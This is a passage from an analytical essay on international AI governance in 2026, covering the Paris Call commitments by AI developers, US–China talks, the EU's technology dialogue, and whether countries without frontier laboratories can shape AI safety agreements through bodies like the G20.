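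The developers promised to disclose known risks and to provide ways of interrupting their models. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), evaluations should cover malicious use and loss of control, and a public directory would collect the non-sensitive results. But the signatories set no deadlines, penalties or common limits on risk. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text lacks enforcement power (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026). The agreement shows that governments without a frontier laboratory can get promises from American companies without the US government signing, though such promises may commit the companies to little.

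The American and Chinese talks have not produced much in public either, so the difference is mainly in who took part. The United States and China are the world's two largest national economies and its main military rivals, so frontier capacity may not explain that difference. Trump and Xi would have had plenty to discuss even if neither country had an AI laboratory. No small country has a frontier developer, so there is none to compare them with.

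The EU has great economic weight but no frontier laboratory, which makes it the closest thing to a test of whether general power can get a hearing on AI. In July, according to Ya Libnan, an EU delegation was in the United States to settle the scope of a technology dialogue expected to cover frontier models, chip supply and cyber security. General power therefore seems to be enough to start a conversation about AI.

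Frontier capacity matters more for what a government can promise. An incident channel is most useful when the official who answers can find out what a model did and order the developer to stop it. American officials can do this with OpenAI and Chinese officials with Moonshot, but Finland's president can do it with neither, whatever his views on AI safety. A country like Finland could still benefit from warnings, but it would have few to give in return. If France had a frontier developer, it probably still wouldn't have been invited to Shenzhen, but Washington and Beijing would both have had a reason to ask what it intended to release.

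Countries without such a developer are now turning to international bodies they already belong to. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that the EU is pursuing global rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, hoping that Trump's defeat in the midterm elections will make him more willing to agree. The British and Japanese prime ministers took part in Macron's meeting, but neither was among the six leaders who signed. Andy Burnham wants to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. The G20 works by consensus, so the United States and China, which are both members, can each block a text they dislike.
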